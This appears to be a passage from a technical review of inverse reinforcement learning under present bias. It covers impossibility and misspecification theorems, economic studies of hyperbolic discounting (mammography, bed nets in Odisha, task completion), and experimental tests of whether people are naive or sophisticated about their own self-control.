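Naive and sophisticated agents produced similar scores in every column, but this does not show that mistaking one for the other is harmless, because Shah and colleagues never fitted a sophisticated model to a naive agent or the reverse. Their learners with a fixed model assumed neither type, and the others learned the bias from the agent's own choices. Peysakhovich did test this kind of mismatch, using two versions of an impulsive system.

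### Predicting choices and recovering rewards

Shah and colleagues also moved the walls in each grid, kept the rewards the same and tested whether the learners could predict what the agents would do. For naive agents, the exact planner predicted 24.9 per cent of actions, hardly better than choosing among the five actions at random, although its inferred rewards earned 96.1 per cent. Another learner trained the network and the rewards together, without first teaching the network to plan optimally. It predicted 71.1 per cent of actions, but its rewards earned only 2.6 per cent.

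The exact planner predicted only 25.7 per cent of an unbiased agent's actions, so present bias explains little of its poor predictions. High accuracy is difficult on these grids because several actions are often equally good.

The other learner's failure is more serious. Its training did not require it to assign higher rewards to the squares the agent wanted to reach. For example, a network could learn to walk towards low rewards, and so predict an agent's path correctly from rewards with the wrong sign. An optimal planner acting on those rewards would head for the worst squares.

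Human data show a milder version of the same gap. Kim and colleagues trained a network to copy people's actions without inferring any rewards. It predicted 69 per cent of actions at the simulated street crossing and 79 per cent on the highway, beating their model of limited foresight on both tasks. The limited-foresight model's rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 with the standard method's at the crossing and 0.86 on the highway. Repeated runs of a single method agreed only a little better at the crossing and about equally well on the highway. The more realistic model of planning therefore improved the predictions considerably but changed the rewards little more than retraining did.

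Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner can predict behaviour perfectly however wrong its inferred rewards are. They define a planner as any rule that turns rewards into behaviour, and show that for any behaviour and any rewards, some planner produces that behaviour from those rewards. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are. If a learner allows every planner, even a perfect record of what someone does can't rule out any rewards.

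Suppose someone buys a gym membership and goes home. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

- The person always does this, regardless of what they value.
- They look only at the immediate reward, and they enjoy both buying memberships and going home.
- They always choose the option with the lowest immediate reward, and they hate both.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones like these. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the rewards. They argue that absurd explanations are among the shortest because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of human values and biases takes a longer program. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the rewards also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't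 distinguish a person who pursues their goals from one who pursues the opposite and always fails. These arguments are partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language.

More observations won't necessarily help either. A learner needs an assumption about the person's planning or rewards that can't come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Without one, whatever the learner does for the person, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible under some rewards that fit the person's behaviour.

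Considering only naive and sophisticated planners is a strong assumption of this kind. It rules out a person who pursues the opposite of their goals, but Beth's detour could still be explained by either foresight or a dislike of the street. The assumption can also rule out the true explanation. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because the work takes longer than expected. A learner that could explain this only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

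### When a small modelling error has a small effect

Most learners do restrict the planners they consider, so a more practical question is whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can, but does not always. They measure model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the assumed choice probabilities match the true ones and grows as they move apart. They measure reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and true values.

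The negative theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of options. It shows that however small the model error is, there is some true pattern of behaviour for which the reward error is more than half of the largest possible.

In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines which numbers they like. The learner's model is right except when the parameter is almost 0, because it misses that the person then strongly favours one tiny interval. The interval can be so narrow that the true and assumed models almost always agree. But if the learner sees only one choice and it falls in that interval, the choice is evidence that the parameter is near 0, and the learner has no way to know this.

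Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, because it requires the person to deviate from the model at exactly the observed choices. Under two further conditions, they prove that

expected reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error

The average is over the situations the person encounters. The constant c describes how sharply choice probabilities respond to changes in the rewards.

One condition is that a single set of rewards fits the data best. This condition fails for the gym membership unless the learner knows something about the rewards in advance. The other condition is strong log-concavity, which implies that if an option becomes less popular as a reward rises, it can't become more popular again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give an example that violates strong log-concavity, but find that many natural biases satisfy it.

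Beth's choices break the reassuring theorem's condition, so the theorem doesn't cover a sophisticated walker on this map. With α = 5, she takes the short road 16 per cent of the time if the cafe's later benefit is 10, because she might as well eat at the farther donut shop. The figure falls to 8 per cent at a benefit of 20 and 0.1 per cent at 30, because she now wants the cafe and avoids the temptation on the short road. It rises to 99 per cent at 50, because the cafe is then good enough for her to walk past the donuts.

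Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees a small reward error only if the model error is small, and confusing naive and sophisticated agents can be a large model error. For Beth's first choice, the divergence between the sophisticated and naive models is about 0.5, so if the learner already knows the true rewards, each walk raises the odds of the correct model by an average factor of about 1.7.

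A small error about self-awareness can also have a large effect on predicted behaviour. In Sarver's example of the report, a slight rise in β̂ past 5/8 moves the completion date from week 1 to week 4. Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in an ordinary discount factor causes a proportionately small model error, but they do not prove this for β̂.

Their experiments support the optimistic theorem in simpler settings. In one experiment, a simulated agent on a grid could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or risk a longer trip to a larger one. The learner had to infer the larger reward while using too high a discount factor. Its reward error stayed small when the model error was small.

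In another experiment, ten people played a game in which they had to steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players, then blended it in different proportions with a model of near-optimal play. The closer the learner's model was to the players' behaviour, the more accurately the learner inferred where the pad was.

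In each experiment, the learner inferred only one number, so it could not compensate for a wrong model by changing several rewards at once, as the gym learner did when it overestimated both the effort and the benefit of exercise.

### When a mild error reverses a ranking

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard, under which the inferred rewards must lead to exactly the same optimal choices as the true ones. They prove that a learner using the usual model, which allows for noise but not bias, meets this standard only if the person's most likely action in every situation is one of the best under the true rewards. This holds even with perfect data.

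Alice and Beth both fail this test at the door of the donut shop, where either would almost certainly go in even though the cafe is better in the long run. A learner that ignores present bias must therefore get some of the best choices wrong. This is consistent with the high scores in the grid experiments, because one wrong square is a failure under the theorem, while an agent that acts badly on a few squares may still collect 96 per cent of the reward.

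The same paper proves that, for most natural models, the learner also needs exactly the right discount factor. One exception is when only one transition has a reward. Discounting then doesn't affect which choices are best, and nothing else can tempt a present-biased person. The random grids had seven rewards, but one good square could provide most of the score, so they were closer to this exception than a real person's life is.

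Requiring exactly the same choices is strict, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the error instead. They object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use. Doubling every reward produces a large distance without changing any ranking, and two sets of tiny rewards can be close together even when they rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's measure is 0 when two sets of rewards rank all possible courses of action identically and 1 when the rankings are opposite.

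By this measure, a very small error in the assumed behaviour can cause an error arbitrarily close to the maximum. The theorem requires only that choice probabilities vary continuously with the rewards and that the learner considers every set of rewards of a given overall size.

A choice between two options shows why this can happen. Suppose α is 1 and the first option is worth 0.01 more than the second. The person takes the first option 50.25 per cent of the time. If it were worth 0.01 less than the second, they would take it 49.75 per cent of the time. A model that is wrong by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the ranking. This error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure but complete by Skalse and Abate's.

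Which measure is more useful depends on what the learner will do. A mistake that causes a loss of 0.01 when the learner makes the same choice once for the person could matter if the learner makes that choice thousands of times, or uses the rewards in a setting that magnifies the difference. Hong and colleagues give no guarantee about performance because, as they acknowledge, some new environments amplify small disagreements about rewards.

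Neither theorem describes the mistakes about self-awareness very well. The gym learner was not choosing between two nearly equal options, and its model was very wrong about how often the person had expected to exercise, even though it fitted the data perfectly.

### What the correct model leaves open

A learner that assumes the right type can still infer the wrong rewards. In the 2025 AAAI paper that contains the gym example, Skalse and Abate work out what a learner could infer from unlimited data if it knew the person's type, discount rule and noise level. Choice probabilities depend only on how much better one option is than another in the same situation, so a change in rewards that adds the same amount to the value of every option in a situation doesn't affect them. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with the correct naive or sophisticated model can rule out all alternative rewards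 except those that differ from the true ones in this way.

This ambiguity never changes the best course of action for someone who discounts exponentially, provided the environment and discount factor stay the same. It can change the best course for a present-biased person, because an adviser who takes the long-run view doesn't discount as the person does.

In their version of the gym example, a naive person with the original rewards makes exactly the same choices as a naive person who gets 1 from joining, −1 from exercising and no later benefit. In the long run, a visit is worth 14 to the first person and −1 to the second. A learner could infer the fee from a sophisticated person's choices, but not whether exercise had any benefit.

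Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment with a fixed end, some alternative rewards fit all of a person's choices but lead to different behaviour under another discount function, if the two functions differ in how much they discount the first step of delay. The theorem covers switches between naive and sophisticated models only when the discount function changes as well. It therefore doesn't cover a learner that infers rewards from a naive person and uses them to predict a sophisticated one with the same k.

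The gym example shows that transfer can also fail, even when the learner assumed the right type in inferring the rewards. If the person became aware of their present bias, they would buy a membership 27 per cent of the time under the true rewards, but 73 per cent of the time under the alternative rewards. Skalse and Abate leave the effect of assuming the wrong discount function to later work.

A bias can also make choices more informative, if the learner models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe someone who must pass a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell which they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so their choice reveals their preference.

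A learner that knows Beth's type can similarly infer from her detour that the cafe's later benefit is between 19.4 and 37.5. An unbiased walker would choose the cafe whenever that benefit was above 10.

### Results from 2026

Watching a person in different circumstances can reduce ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the learner first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one it expects to be most informative about the rewards it is still unsure of. After n rounds, the loss from acting on the inferred rewards across these environments is roughly proportional to 1/n. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

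This guarantee assumes that the person chooses optimally apart from a known amount of noise. If they don't, Villin and colleagues add an error term proportional to how far the person falls short of the best they could do. Alice falls far short, because she gives up a meal worth 10 for a donut worth 0.

Choosing the environment could still help show how self-aware Beth was, for example by including a day when the donut shop was shut. But the method chooses environments to learn about rewards within a single model, so it would include that day only to resolve uncertainty about whether Beth disliked the street, not to test whether she was naive.

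*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) examines whether such errors fade with time when the observed agent is still discovering which of several options gives the highest reward. When the reward learner was wrong about how uncertain the agent had been at the start, its errors were largest early on and generally shrank as the agent gained experience. When it was wrong about the rule that turned the agent's estimates into choices, it made errors even if it knew the exact choice probabilities.

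A mistake about self-awareness could follow either pattern. If naive people learned from their lapses, they would become sophisticated, and a learner that had assumed sophistication from the start would eventually have the right model. But the university gym members in the study by Sial and colleagues were still overoptimistic, perhaps because of biased memory. For people like them, the learner's assumption could stay wrong for a long time.

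## Mammography records and the limits of inferring self-awareness from choices

Economists have tried to estimate people's self-awareness from records of real decisions instead of assuming it. Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, studied women's decisions whether to have a mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer. A mammogram is unpleasant now and may bring a benefit much later, so a present-biased woman may keep putting it off. Fang and Wang asked how much present bias, and naivety about it, explain why many women don't have mammograms.

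Economists call this kind of model dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that it uses nearly the same mathematics as reward learning in computer science, including the same formula for noisy choice, and that both fields face the same ambiguity about rewards. Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. If mammography records don't identify naivety, a reward learner can't infer it from the same kind of log.

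### What the mammography model has to work out

Fang and Wang's model has to recover the rewards, β, β̂ and δ from how women's circumstances change over time and how often women in each set of circumstances have a mammogram. Each set of circumstances provides one equation, because the log-odds of having a mammogram equal the difference in value between having it and skipping it. But each also has its own unknown reward, so no equations are left to determine β, β̂ and δ.

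*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that this problem is serious even for people known to be sophisticated. For any values of β and δ an analyst picks, exactly one set of rewards reproduces all the choice probabilities, once the reward for one option is fixed as a baseline.

Fang and Wang therefore add exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that some feature of a woman's circumstances affects her future but not what a mammogram is like for her today. An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a mammogram brings a benefit a year later, worth 4 to one group of women and 6 to a second group, who have a family history of cancer. The learner knows these benefits and that α is 1, but not how unpleasant the mammogram is. It observes that 50 per cent of the first group and 73 per cent of the second have a mammogram. The log-odds are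 0 and 1, so an extra benefit of 2 raises them by 1. This means next year's rewards count for half as much as today's, so βδ is ½ and the mammogram's immediate unpleasantness is 2.

This depends on the appointment being equally burdensome for both groups. It may be worse for women with a family history if they dread the result. Women with no present bias would produce the same two rates if the burden were 4 for the first group and 5 for the second.

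Fang and Wang reported evidence of both present bias and naivety.

### How self-awareness could show up in the records

The example so far contains no information about β̂ because it involves no later choice. β̂ determines the choice probabilities that people expect of themselves, and these don't appear in the data, so Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, assumes that people are sophisticated.

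Earlier decisions can still reflect a person's expectations. Suppose a woman can have the mammogram only if she signed up with a clinic the year before. Signing up is worth more to her if she expects to go. As in the gym example, her choices are noisy and she knows it. The table shows two explanations that fit the same records.

| | Sophisticated women | Naive women |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.50 | 0.57 |
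| δ | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Cost of signing up | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Cost of the mammogram | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Sign-up rates in the two groups | 38% and 61% | 38% and 61% |
| Mammogram rates after signing up | 50% and 73% | 50% and 73% |

The naive women expect to go for mammograms more often than they will, which makes signing up more attractive. A lower δ and a higher sign-up cost cancel this out. Partially naive women with a β̂ of 0.75 and a δ of about 0.89 would also fit the records.

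If the learner knew that δ was 1, it could rule out the fully naive explanation, so Tsubota's reason for assuming sophistication is a little too broad. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi prove in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (2025) that, in a three-period model, β and β̂ can both be recovered if δ is known and the data vary enough. If δ isn't known, the data generally fit a range of combinations.

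A third group of women would also help. If their benefit were 8, the sophisticated model would predict that 84 per cent of them sign up, and the naive model 80 per cent. Telling these two rates apart would take about 400 women in that group alone, even if the learner knew every other rate exactly.

### The dispute over the proof

Fang and Wang went further and offered a proof that enough exclusion restrictions identify everything in their model, including β̂. The proof relies on counting equations. Each restriction adds an equation, and with at least four restrictions there are more equations than unknowns.

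Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”*, show that this isn't enough. Fang and Wang's proof relies on a theorem under which a system with more equations than unknowns has no solution for almost all conceivable data. They reasoned that because their data came from the model, the true values must be a solution, and therefore the only one. But data that come from the model are among the rare exceptions to the theorem, so it can't be used to determine how many solutions they have.

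In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, three measurements each equal the sum of the same two unknowns. Three numbers picked at random would almost never be equal, so there would usually be no solution. If the measurements do come from this model, they will all be the same, say 10, and the unknowns could be 3 and 7, 4 and 6, or any other pair with that sum. In another example, two measurements both equal a single unknown, so the data determine it. The proof would apply equally to both examples, so it can't establish which one the mammography model resembles. Abbring and Daljord also point out that Fang and Wang never checked a condition that the theorem requires.

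The objection removes the guarantee that the mammography estimates are the only ones that fit. It doesn't show that they are wrong, or that other values would fit equally well. Abbring and Daljord call the result void rather than false. With Fedor Iskhakov, they say in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* that Chan's similar model of welfare claims is probably identified, and that Fang and Wang's model may be too. Fang and Wang's estimate of naivety is more doubtful, because the new proofs cover only sophisticated people.

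Even for sophisticated people, the new proofs guarantee less than Fang and Wang had hoped. Two exclusion restrictions generally narrow β and δ to a finite number of pairs, each with its own set of rewards. The maximum number of pairs depends on how many periods the decision lasts or, if it has no fixed end, on how many circumstances people can be in.

Estimating β and δ separately from a limited sample is harder still because they play such similar roles in the equations, though their product βδ can be estimated precisely. Exclusion restrictions show how strongly people respond to future rewards, but they don't capture preference reversals well.

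Other assumptions can replace these restrictions. Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, obtain results for both sophisticated and naive people when one option ends the sequence of decisions and the rewards stay the same over time.

### One task with unknown costs

A log of when people finish a task is less informative than the mammography data because it may contain nothing about their circumstances. Heidhues and Strack proved that such a log can fit any β when how burdensome the task is remains unknown, and a three-day example shows why.

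Suppose someone often has to file a form within three days. The cost of filing depends on how busy they are, and each day it is low with probability ¼, medium with probability ¼ and high with probability ½. Assume that δ is 1 and there is no other noise. The learner doesn't know the costs, but it sees that the person files on the first day 25 per cent of the time. When they don't, they file on the second day 50 per cent of the time, and otherwise they have to file on the third. Each row of the table fits this record exactly.

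| β | Low, medium and high cost | How costly waiting feels on day 1 | How costly waiting feels on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 7 and 12 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 1, 5 and 13 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 1, 3 and 14 | 2.5 | 4 |

In the last row, the average cost is 8. On day 2, leaving the form until day 3 feels like a cost of 4, so the person files if today's cost is 1 or 3. On day 1, they expect to do that, which makes the expected cost of waiting ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 + ½ × 8 = 5. This feels like 2.5, so they file only if the cost is 1.

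The same row fits a naive person, who expects to file on day 2 if the cost is below 8 rather than below 4. With either cutoff, the person expects to file at a cost of 1 or 3. The record therefore gives no information about present bias or self-awareness.

The average cost is 8 in every row, so knowing the average wouldn't help. Heidhues and Strack prove that if the task is compulsory, or the penalty for missing it is unknown, any record the model allows could have come from someone with no present bias and a δ of 1, whatever the average and variance of the costs.

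Familiar cost distributions can cause the same confusion. In another example, Heidhues and Strack give people ten days to pay a parking fine or lose a further $5. They compare someone with no present bias with a sophisticated person whose β is 0.7, each with costs drawn from a different distribution of the same standard shape. The chances of paying differ by less than 1 per cent on every day. They add that Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider independently found that very different values of β could explain real parking ticket payments in New York.

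In Heidhues and Strack's model, where the costs follow the same distribution every day, even a sophisticated person never wants an earlier deadline. An extra day gives them another chance of a low cost, and this outweighs the harm from further delay. A lack of interest in an earlier deadline is therefore also not a sign of naivety in this model. A sophisticated person might want one if they expected the task to become more costly, as in the example of the report and the cinema.

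Heidhues and Strack suggest also measuring how much the person would pay each day to hand over the task, which shows how costly waiting feels. Suppose the amounts are 6 on day 1 and 8 on day 2, on the same scale as the costs, and the learner assumes the person is sophisticated. Before discounting, waiting must then have an expected cost of 6/β on day 1 and 8/β on day 2. Someone who waits on day 1 will wait again on day 2 half the time, which contributes half of 8/β, or 4/β, to the day 1 cost. Filing on day 2 must contribute the other 2/β.

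The person files on day 2 only if the cost is below 8, and in half of those cases it is below 6. Filing on day 2 can therefore contribute no more than ¼ × 6 + ¼ × 8 = 3.5, so β must be above 0.57. The payments rule out a β of ½, which the dates alone could not do, but moderate present bias or none is still possible. More periods would add more limits like this one.

### Bed nets in Odisha

Mahajan and colleagues had more than a log of choices. Their data came from a trial in rural Odisha, an Indian state where malaria is common. In 2007, a micro-lender offered its clients insecticide-treated bed nets, which they could pay for over a year. The nets needed fresh insecticide after six and twelve months.

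Households could choose between two contracts. Under the standard contract, a single net cost 173 rupees, and each re-treatment cost another 15 rupees, paid in cash on the day. Under the commitment contract, the net and both re-treatments cost 203 rupees, all on credit. A day's farm work paid about 50 rupees.

Of the 566 households in the analysis, 141 bought nets under the standard contract, 146 bought them under the commitment contract and 279 bought none. After six months, households had re-treated 36 per cent of the nets under the standard contract and 92 per cent of those under the commitment contract. After a year, the figures were 19 and 84 per cent.

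Before the sale, the researchers had also asked each household two sets of questions, one of them about malaria. People held up zero to ten fingers to show how likely they thought an adult was to catch it within a year when sleeping without a net, under an untreated net or under a treated one. These beliefs provide the exclusion restriction. A household with more faith in treated nets expects a larger future benefit from one, but should find paying for it no more or less unpleasant.

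The other questions offered a choice between 10 rupees in one month and a sum of up to 16 in four months, then the same choice with both dates moved three months later. About a quarter of households reversed their preference at least once, taking the earlier payment when the dates were nearer and the later one when they were further off. The model uses these reversals as an imperfect sign of present bias. They are only a rough sign because β alone can't reverse a choice between two future payments.

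With this information, the estimation works backwards. The analyst first estimates rewards from the final period, when people have no later choice to consider, and then estimates βδ from how strongly choices in the middle period respond to people's beliefs about the future. Choices in the first period depend on what people expect to do in the middle one, and these expectations differ by type. For a sophisticated person, β̂δ equals βδ, which is already known, so only δ remains to be found. For a naive person, β̂δ equals δ, and the data provide only bounds unless the analyst adds another assumption, such as Mahajan and colleagues' assumption that δ is the same for everyone.

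They estimate that about one-third of households have no present bias, one-half are naive and one-sixth are sophisticated. The estimated β is 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones. During the study, present bias raised a household's expected malaria costs by a median of about four times the price of a net.

The split between naive and sophisticated households depends heavily on a formula. Because the sample is small, Mahajan and colleagues borrow a rule from genetics that sets all three shares from a single number, ψ. The share without present bias is ψ², the naive share is 2ψ(1 − ψ) and the sophisticated share is (1 − ψ)². The value of ψ can differ between households that reversed a preference and those that didn't, but within each group the three shares can't vary independently. If one-third of a group has no present bias, ψ is about 0.58, and the formula makes 49 per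 cent naive and 18 per cent sophisticated, which almost exactly matches the published shares. The study is therefore better evidence that present bias is common than that naive households outnumber sophisticated ones by about three to one.

The very low estimates of β also call for some caution. The model infers strong present bias when purchases respond weakly to beliefs about malaria. Many people reported those beliefs with none, five or ten fingers, so their answers may be crude measures. That could make purchases look less responsive to beliefs than they were, and the estimates of β too low.

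In these estimates, naive households bought the commitment contract more often than sophisticated ones, although economists often treat buying a commitment product as proof of sophistication. A possible reason is that the two re-treatments cost 30 rupees under either contract. A naive household that fully expected to re-treat its nets would have seen the commitment contract as the same purchase without the need to find cash later. A reward learner that took buying the contract as proof of sophistication would have misclassified many of these buyers.

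Mahajan and colleagues allow only for full naivety and full sophistication in their estimates. If people can be partially naive, their theorem narrows β, β̂ and δ only to a range of combinations unless δ is known. Even with the beliefs, the payment questions and the two contracts, the method can estimate how common each type is, but not which type a given household belongs to.

### What a learner can claim from behaviour logs

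A reward learner usually has less information than this, and often has to advise one particular person. With enough data, it can predict what that person will do in familiar circumstances. If there is also good reason to think that some feature of those circumstances affects only the future, it can estimate βδ, the weight the person gives the next period relative to the present.

A reward learner can't normally claim to know how well a person foresees their own behaviour. It may seem to have inferred this from a log of choices when it has assumed it, for example by fixing the discount factor δ, choosing a shape for the distribution of costs or allowing only two types of people. The learner should therefore also report what it would infer under other plausible assumptions. Advice that is good under all of these assumptions doesn't depend on knowing how self-aware the person is.

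The two models sometimes lead to different advice. Suppose the clinic in the mammography example introduces appointments that women can't skip once they have signed up. In the group with a family history, 61 per cent signed up before the change. The sophisticated model predicts that this will rise to 73 per cent, because it assumes these women value being held to their plan. The naive model predicts only 63 per cent, because it assumes they already expected to go. Both models fit the old records perfectly, so a learner that had only those records couldn't predict which result the clinic would see. It would also need data on how likely the women thought they were to go, or on what they did when offered different options.

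## An unused extra chance, a prediction and a commitment offer as tests of self-awareness

A log of choices made under fixed conditions can fit both a naive and a sophisticated person, as the clinic records did. An observer can learn more by changing the person's options. Freeman (2021), in *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation*, shows that giving someone one more chance to do a task can reveal their self-awareness even if they don't use it. An unused extra chance can make a naive person finish later or a sophisticated person finish earlier, but not the other way round.

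### Adding a chance that goes unused

Suppose someone must do a task exactly once, with β = ½ and δ = 1. The table shows the cost of doing the task in each available week and when each person finishes.

| Available weeks and costs | Naive person finishes in | Sophisticated person finishes in |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (3) and week 3 (7) | Week 1 | Week 1 |
| The same, plus week 2 (5) | Week 3 | Week 1 |
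| Week 1 (3) and week 2 (5) | Week 2 | Week 2 |
| The same, plus week 3 (8) | Week 3 | Week 1 |

In the first row, week 3's cost of 7 feels like 3.5 from week 1, so both people do the task immediately at a cost of 3. When week 2 is also available, its cost of 5 feels like only 2.5 from week 1, so the naive person waits. In week 2, they face the full 5 immediately or a later cost that feels like 3.5, so they wait again and finish in week 3. The sophisticated person foresees that waiting would lead to this second delay, so they still do the task in week 1.

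In the third row, both people wait for week 2, because 2.5 is less than 3. Adding week 3 at a cost of 8 gives them a reason to put the task off again in week 2, when that cost feels like 4. The sophisticated person realises that waiting would mean finishing in week 3, at a cost that also feels like 4 from week 1, so they do the task immediately. The naive person still plans to finish in week 2 but ends up doing so in week 3. This delay is not evidence of naivety, because the naive person used the added chance. An ordinary discounter with no present bias and a δ of 0.55 would make the same choices as the naive person.

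The general argument doesn't depend on these numbers or on the two-parameter discount rule. A naive person judges waiting by whichever future chance looks best today. An extra chance can only make waiting look better, so it can't prompt them to act sooner. A sophisticated person judges waiting by what they will actually do, so an extra chance changes nothing unless they would use it when it came. In that case, they either wait and use it or act before it comes.

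With more than three chances, a sophisticated person can also finish later than before. In the film-night example, adding the fourth week moves their finish from week 1 to week 2. But the proofs in an earlier version of the paper, *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (2016), show that they never leave an extra chance unused and then finish after it. Doing so is a more reliable sign of naivety than finishing later than before.

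A reward learner that sees the person's choices from both sets of options can't make a wrong assumption fit by adjusting a reward. Suppose it knows everything in the first two rows except week 1's cost, and sees the naive person move from week 1 to week 3. If it assumes naivety, it infers a cost between 2.5 and 3.5. If it assumes sophistication, the cost must be at most 3.5 to explain the first choice and above 3.5 to explain the second, so no value fits.

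A learner that wrongly assumes sophistication also fails when choices are noisy. With α = 2 and noise only in week 1's choice, the naive person does the task in week 1 about 73 per cent of the time without the extra chance and 27 per cent with it. The learner predicts the same rate in both cases, whatever cost it infers.

### Partial naivety and other explanations

Finishing after an unused extra chance rules out full sophistication, and finishing earlier because of one rules out full naivety. A partially naive person can do both. Suppose β̂ is 0.65 and the costs in weeks 1 and 2 are still 3 and 5:

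- If week 3 costs 7, the person expects to put the task off in week 2, because 7 × 0.65 is less than 5. Adding week 3 to the first two weeks therefore moves them from week 2 to week 1.
- If week 3 costs 8, they expect to do the task in week 2, because 8 × 0.65 is more than 5. Adding week 2 to the other two weeks therefore moves them from week 1 to week 3.

Anyone who makes both moves must have a β̂ between 5/8 and 5/7. Freeman suggests measuring β̂ this way, but that requires knowing β, δ and the costs. The direction of a move can be informative even when those values are unknown.

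The test requires that the original costs stay the same when the extra chance appears and that the person know all the costs in advance. The person must also have no way to commit to a date, and the extra chance must not tell them anything new. For example, a student whose professor extends a deadline might decide that the work is less urgent than it seemed and finish later without being naive.

Uncertain costs can also produce a false sign of naivety. Suppose someone with no present bias can do a task at a cost of 3 in week 1 or 4 in week 3. They do it in week 1. Now suppose they can also do it in week 2, when the cost is equally likely to be 1 or 9. They don't learn which until then. Waiting has an expected cost of ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5, so they wait. Half the time, the week 2 cost turns out to be 9, so they leave the extra chance unused and finish in week 3, even though they haven't misjudged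 themselves.

Finishing earlier has another possible explanation. Freeman shows that people may act early to avoid temptation when resisting it takes effort, even if their preferences never reverse.

### The test with real work

Freeman and Laughren (2024), in *Task completion without commitment*, tried the test on 82 people who had to transcribe strings of Greek characters. One schedule required 16 strings if they worked on the first day, 20 on the second or 25 on the third, and participants also faced versions with one of these days removed. For each schedule, they chose between working "today" and "not today". The researchers had picked one schedule at random to determine the work participants had to do.

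Most people wanted to get the work over with. In choices between two days, they chose to work immediately 78 per cent of the time, and about half the time even when waiting would have meant less work. Fifty of the 82 were consistent in every complete set of choices, so the test could not show how self-aware they were. A learner that assumed these people were present-biased could have wrongly concluded that they worked early because they anticipated their own bias.

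Among the complete sets of choices, 9 per cent included an earlier finish that suggested sophistication and 1 per cent a later finish that suggested naivety. Random choices would have produced these patterns 28 and 11 per cent of the time, so mistakes alone would also make sophistication look more common than naivety. Freeman and Laughren conclude that their results provide little evidence about self-awareness.

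### Asking people what they will do

A more direct method is to ask people how likely they are to follow through. In the clinic example, women with a family history who had signed up would put their chance of having the mammogram at 73 per cent if they were sophisticated and 96 per cent if they were naive.

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) compared 100 participants' predictions with their behaviour over seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, immediately or on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gave an estimated β of 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin estimate from the predictions that participants understood at most 24 per cent of their present bias. For someone with average present bias, this means a β̂ of at least 0.96, which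 is close to full naivety.

*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports much more awareness in a three-day online experiment that 115 people completed. Participants chose about 14 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, and had predicted a difference of about 10 per cent. For effort, estimates of β ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 and estimates of β̂ from 0.80 to 0.88, depending on the statistical model. About three quarters of participants foresaw the direction of their bias over both effort and money, though not always its full size.

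Cerrone and colleagues paid everyone on the third day, which let them separate the timing of the work from the timing of the money. On average, they found no clear present bias over money. Augenblick and Rabin's method assumes that present bias and self-awareness are the same for work and money. When Cerrone and colleagues imposed that assumption on their data, β and β̂ moved closer together, making participants look more self-aware. The assumption therefore doesn't seem to explain why Augenblick and Rabin found so little awareness. The difference in results may come from the participants or the much shorter time span, so a learner shouldn't assume that an estimate of self-awareness from one setting will hold in another.

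Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment by Fedyk in which people predicted others' present bias better than their own. A learner that asks someone how people like them usually behave, instead of how they will behave themselves, could therefore overestimate how well that person knows their own bias.

Asking people to predict their choices can change those choices and so make the predictions more accurate. Cerrone and colleagues paid participants 20p if a randomly chosen prediction was within two jobs of their actual choice. They kept the bonus small because sophisticated participants could have used a larger one as a commitment device, by predicting hard work to give their later selves a reason to do it. Freeman adds that people may also try to match their predictions because they like to be consistent.

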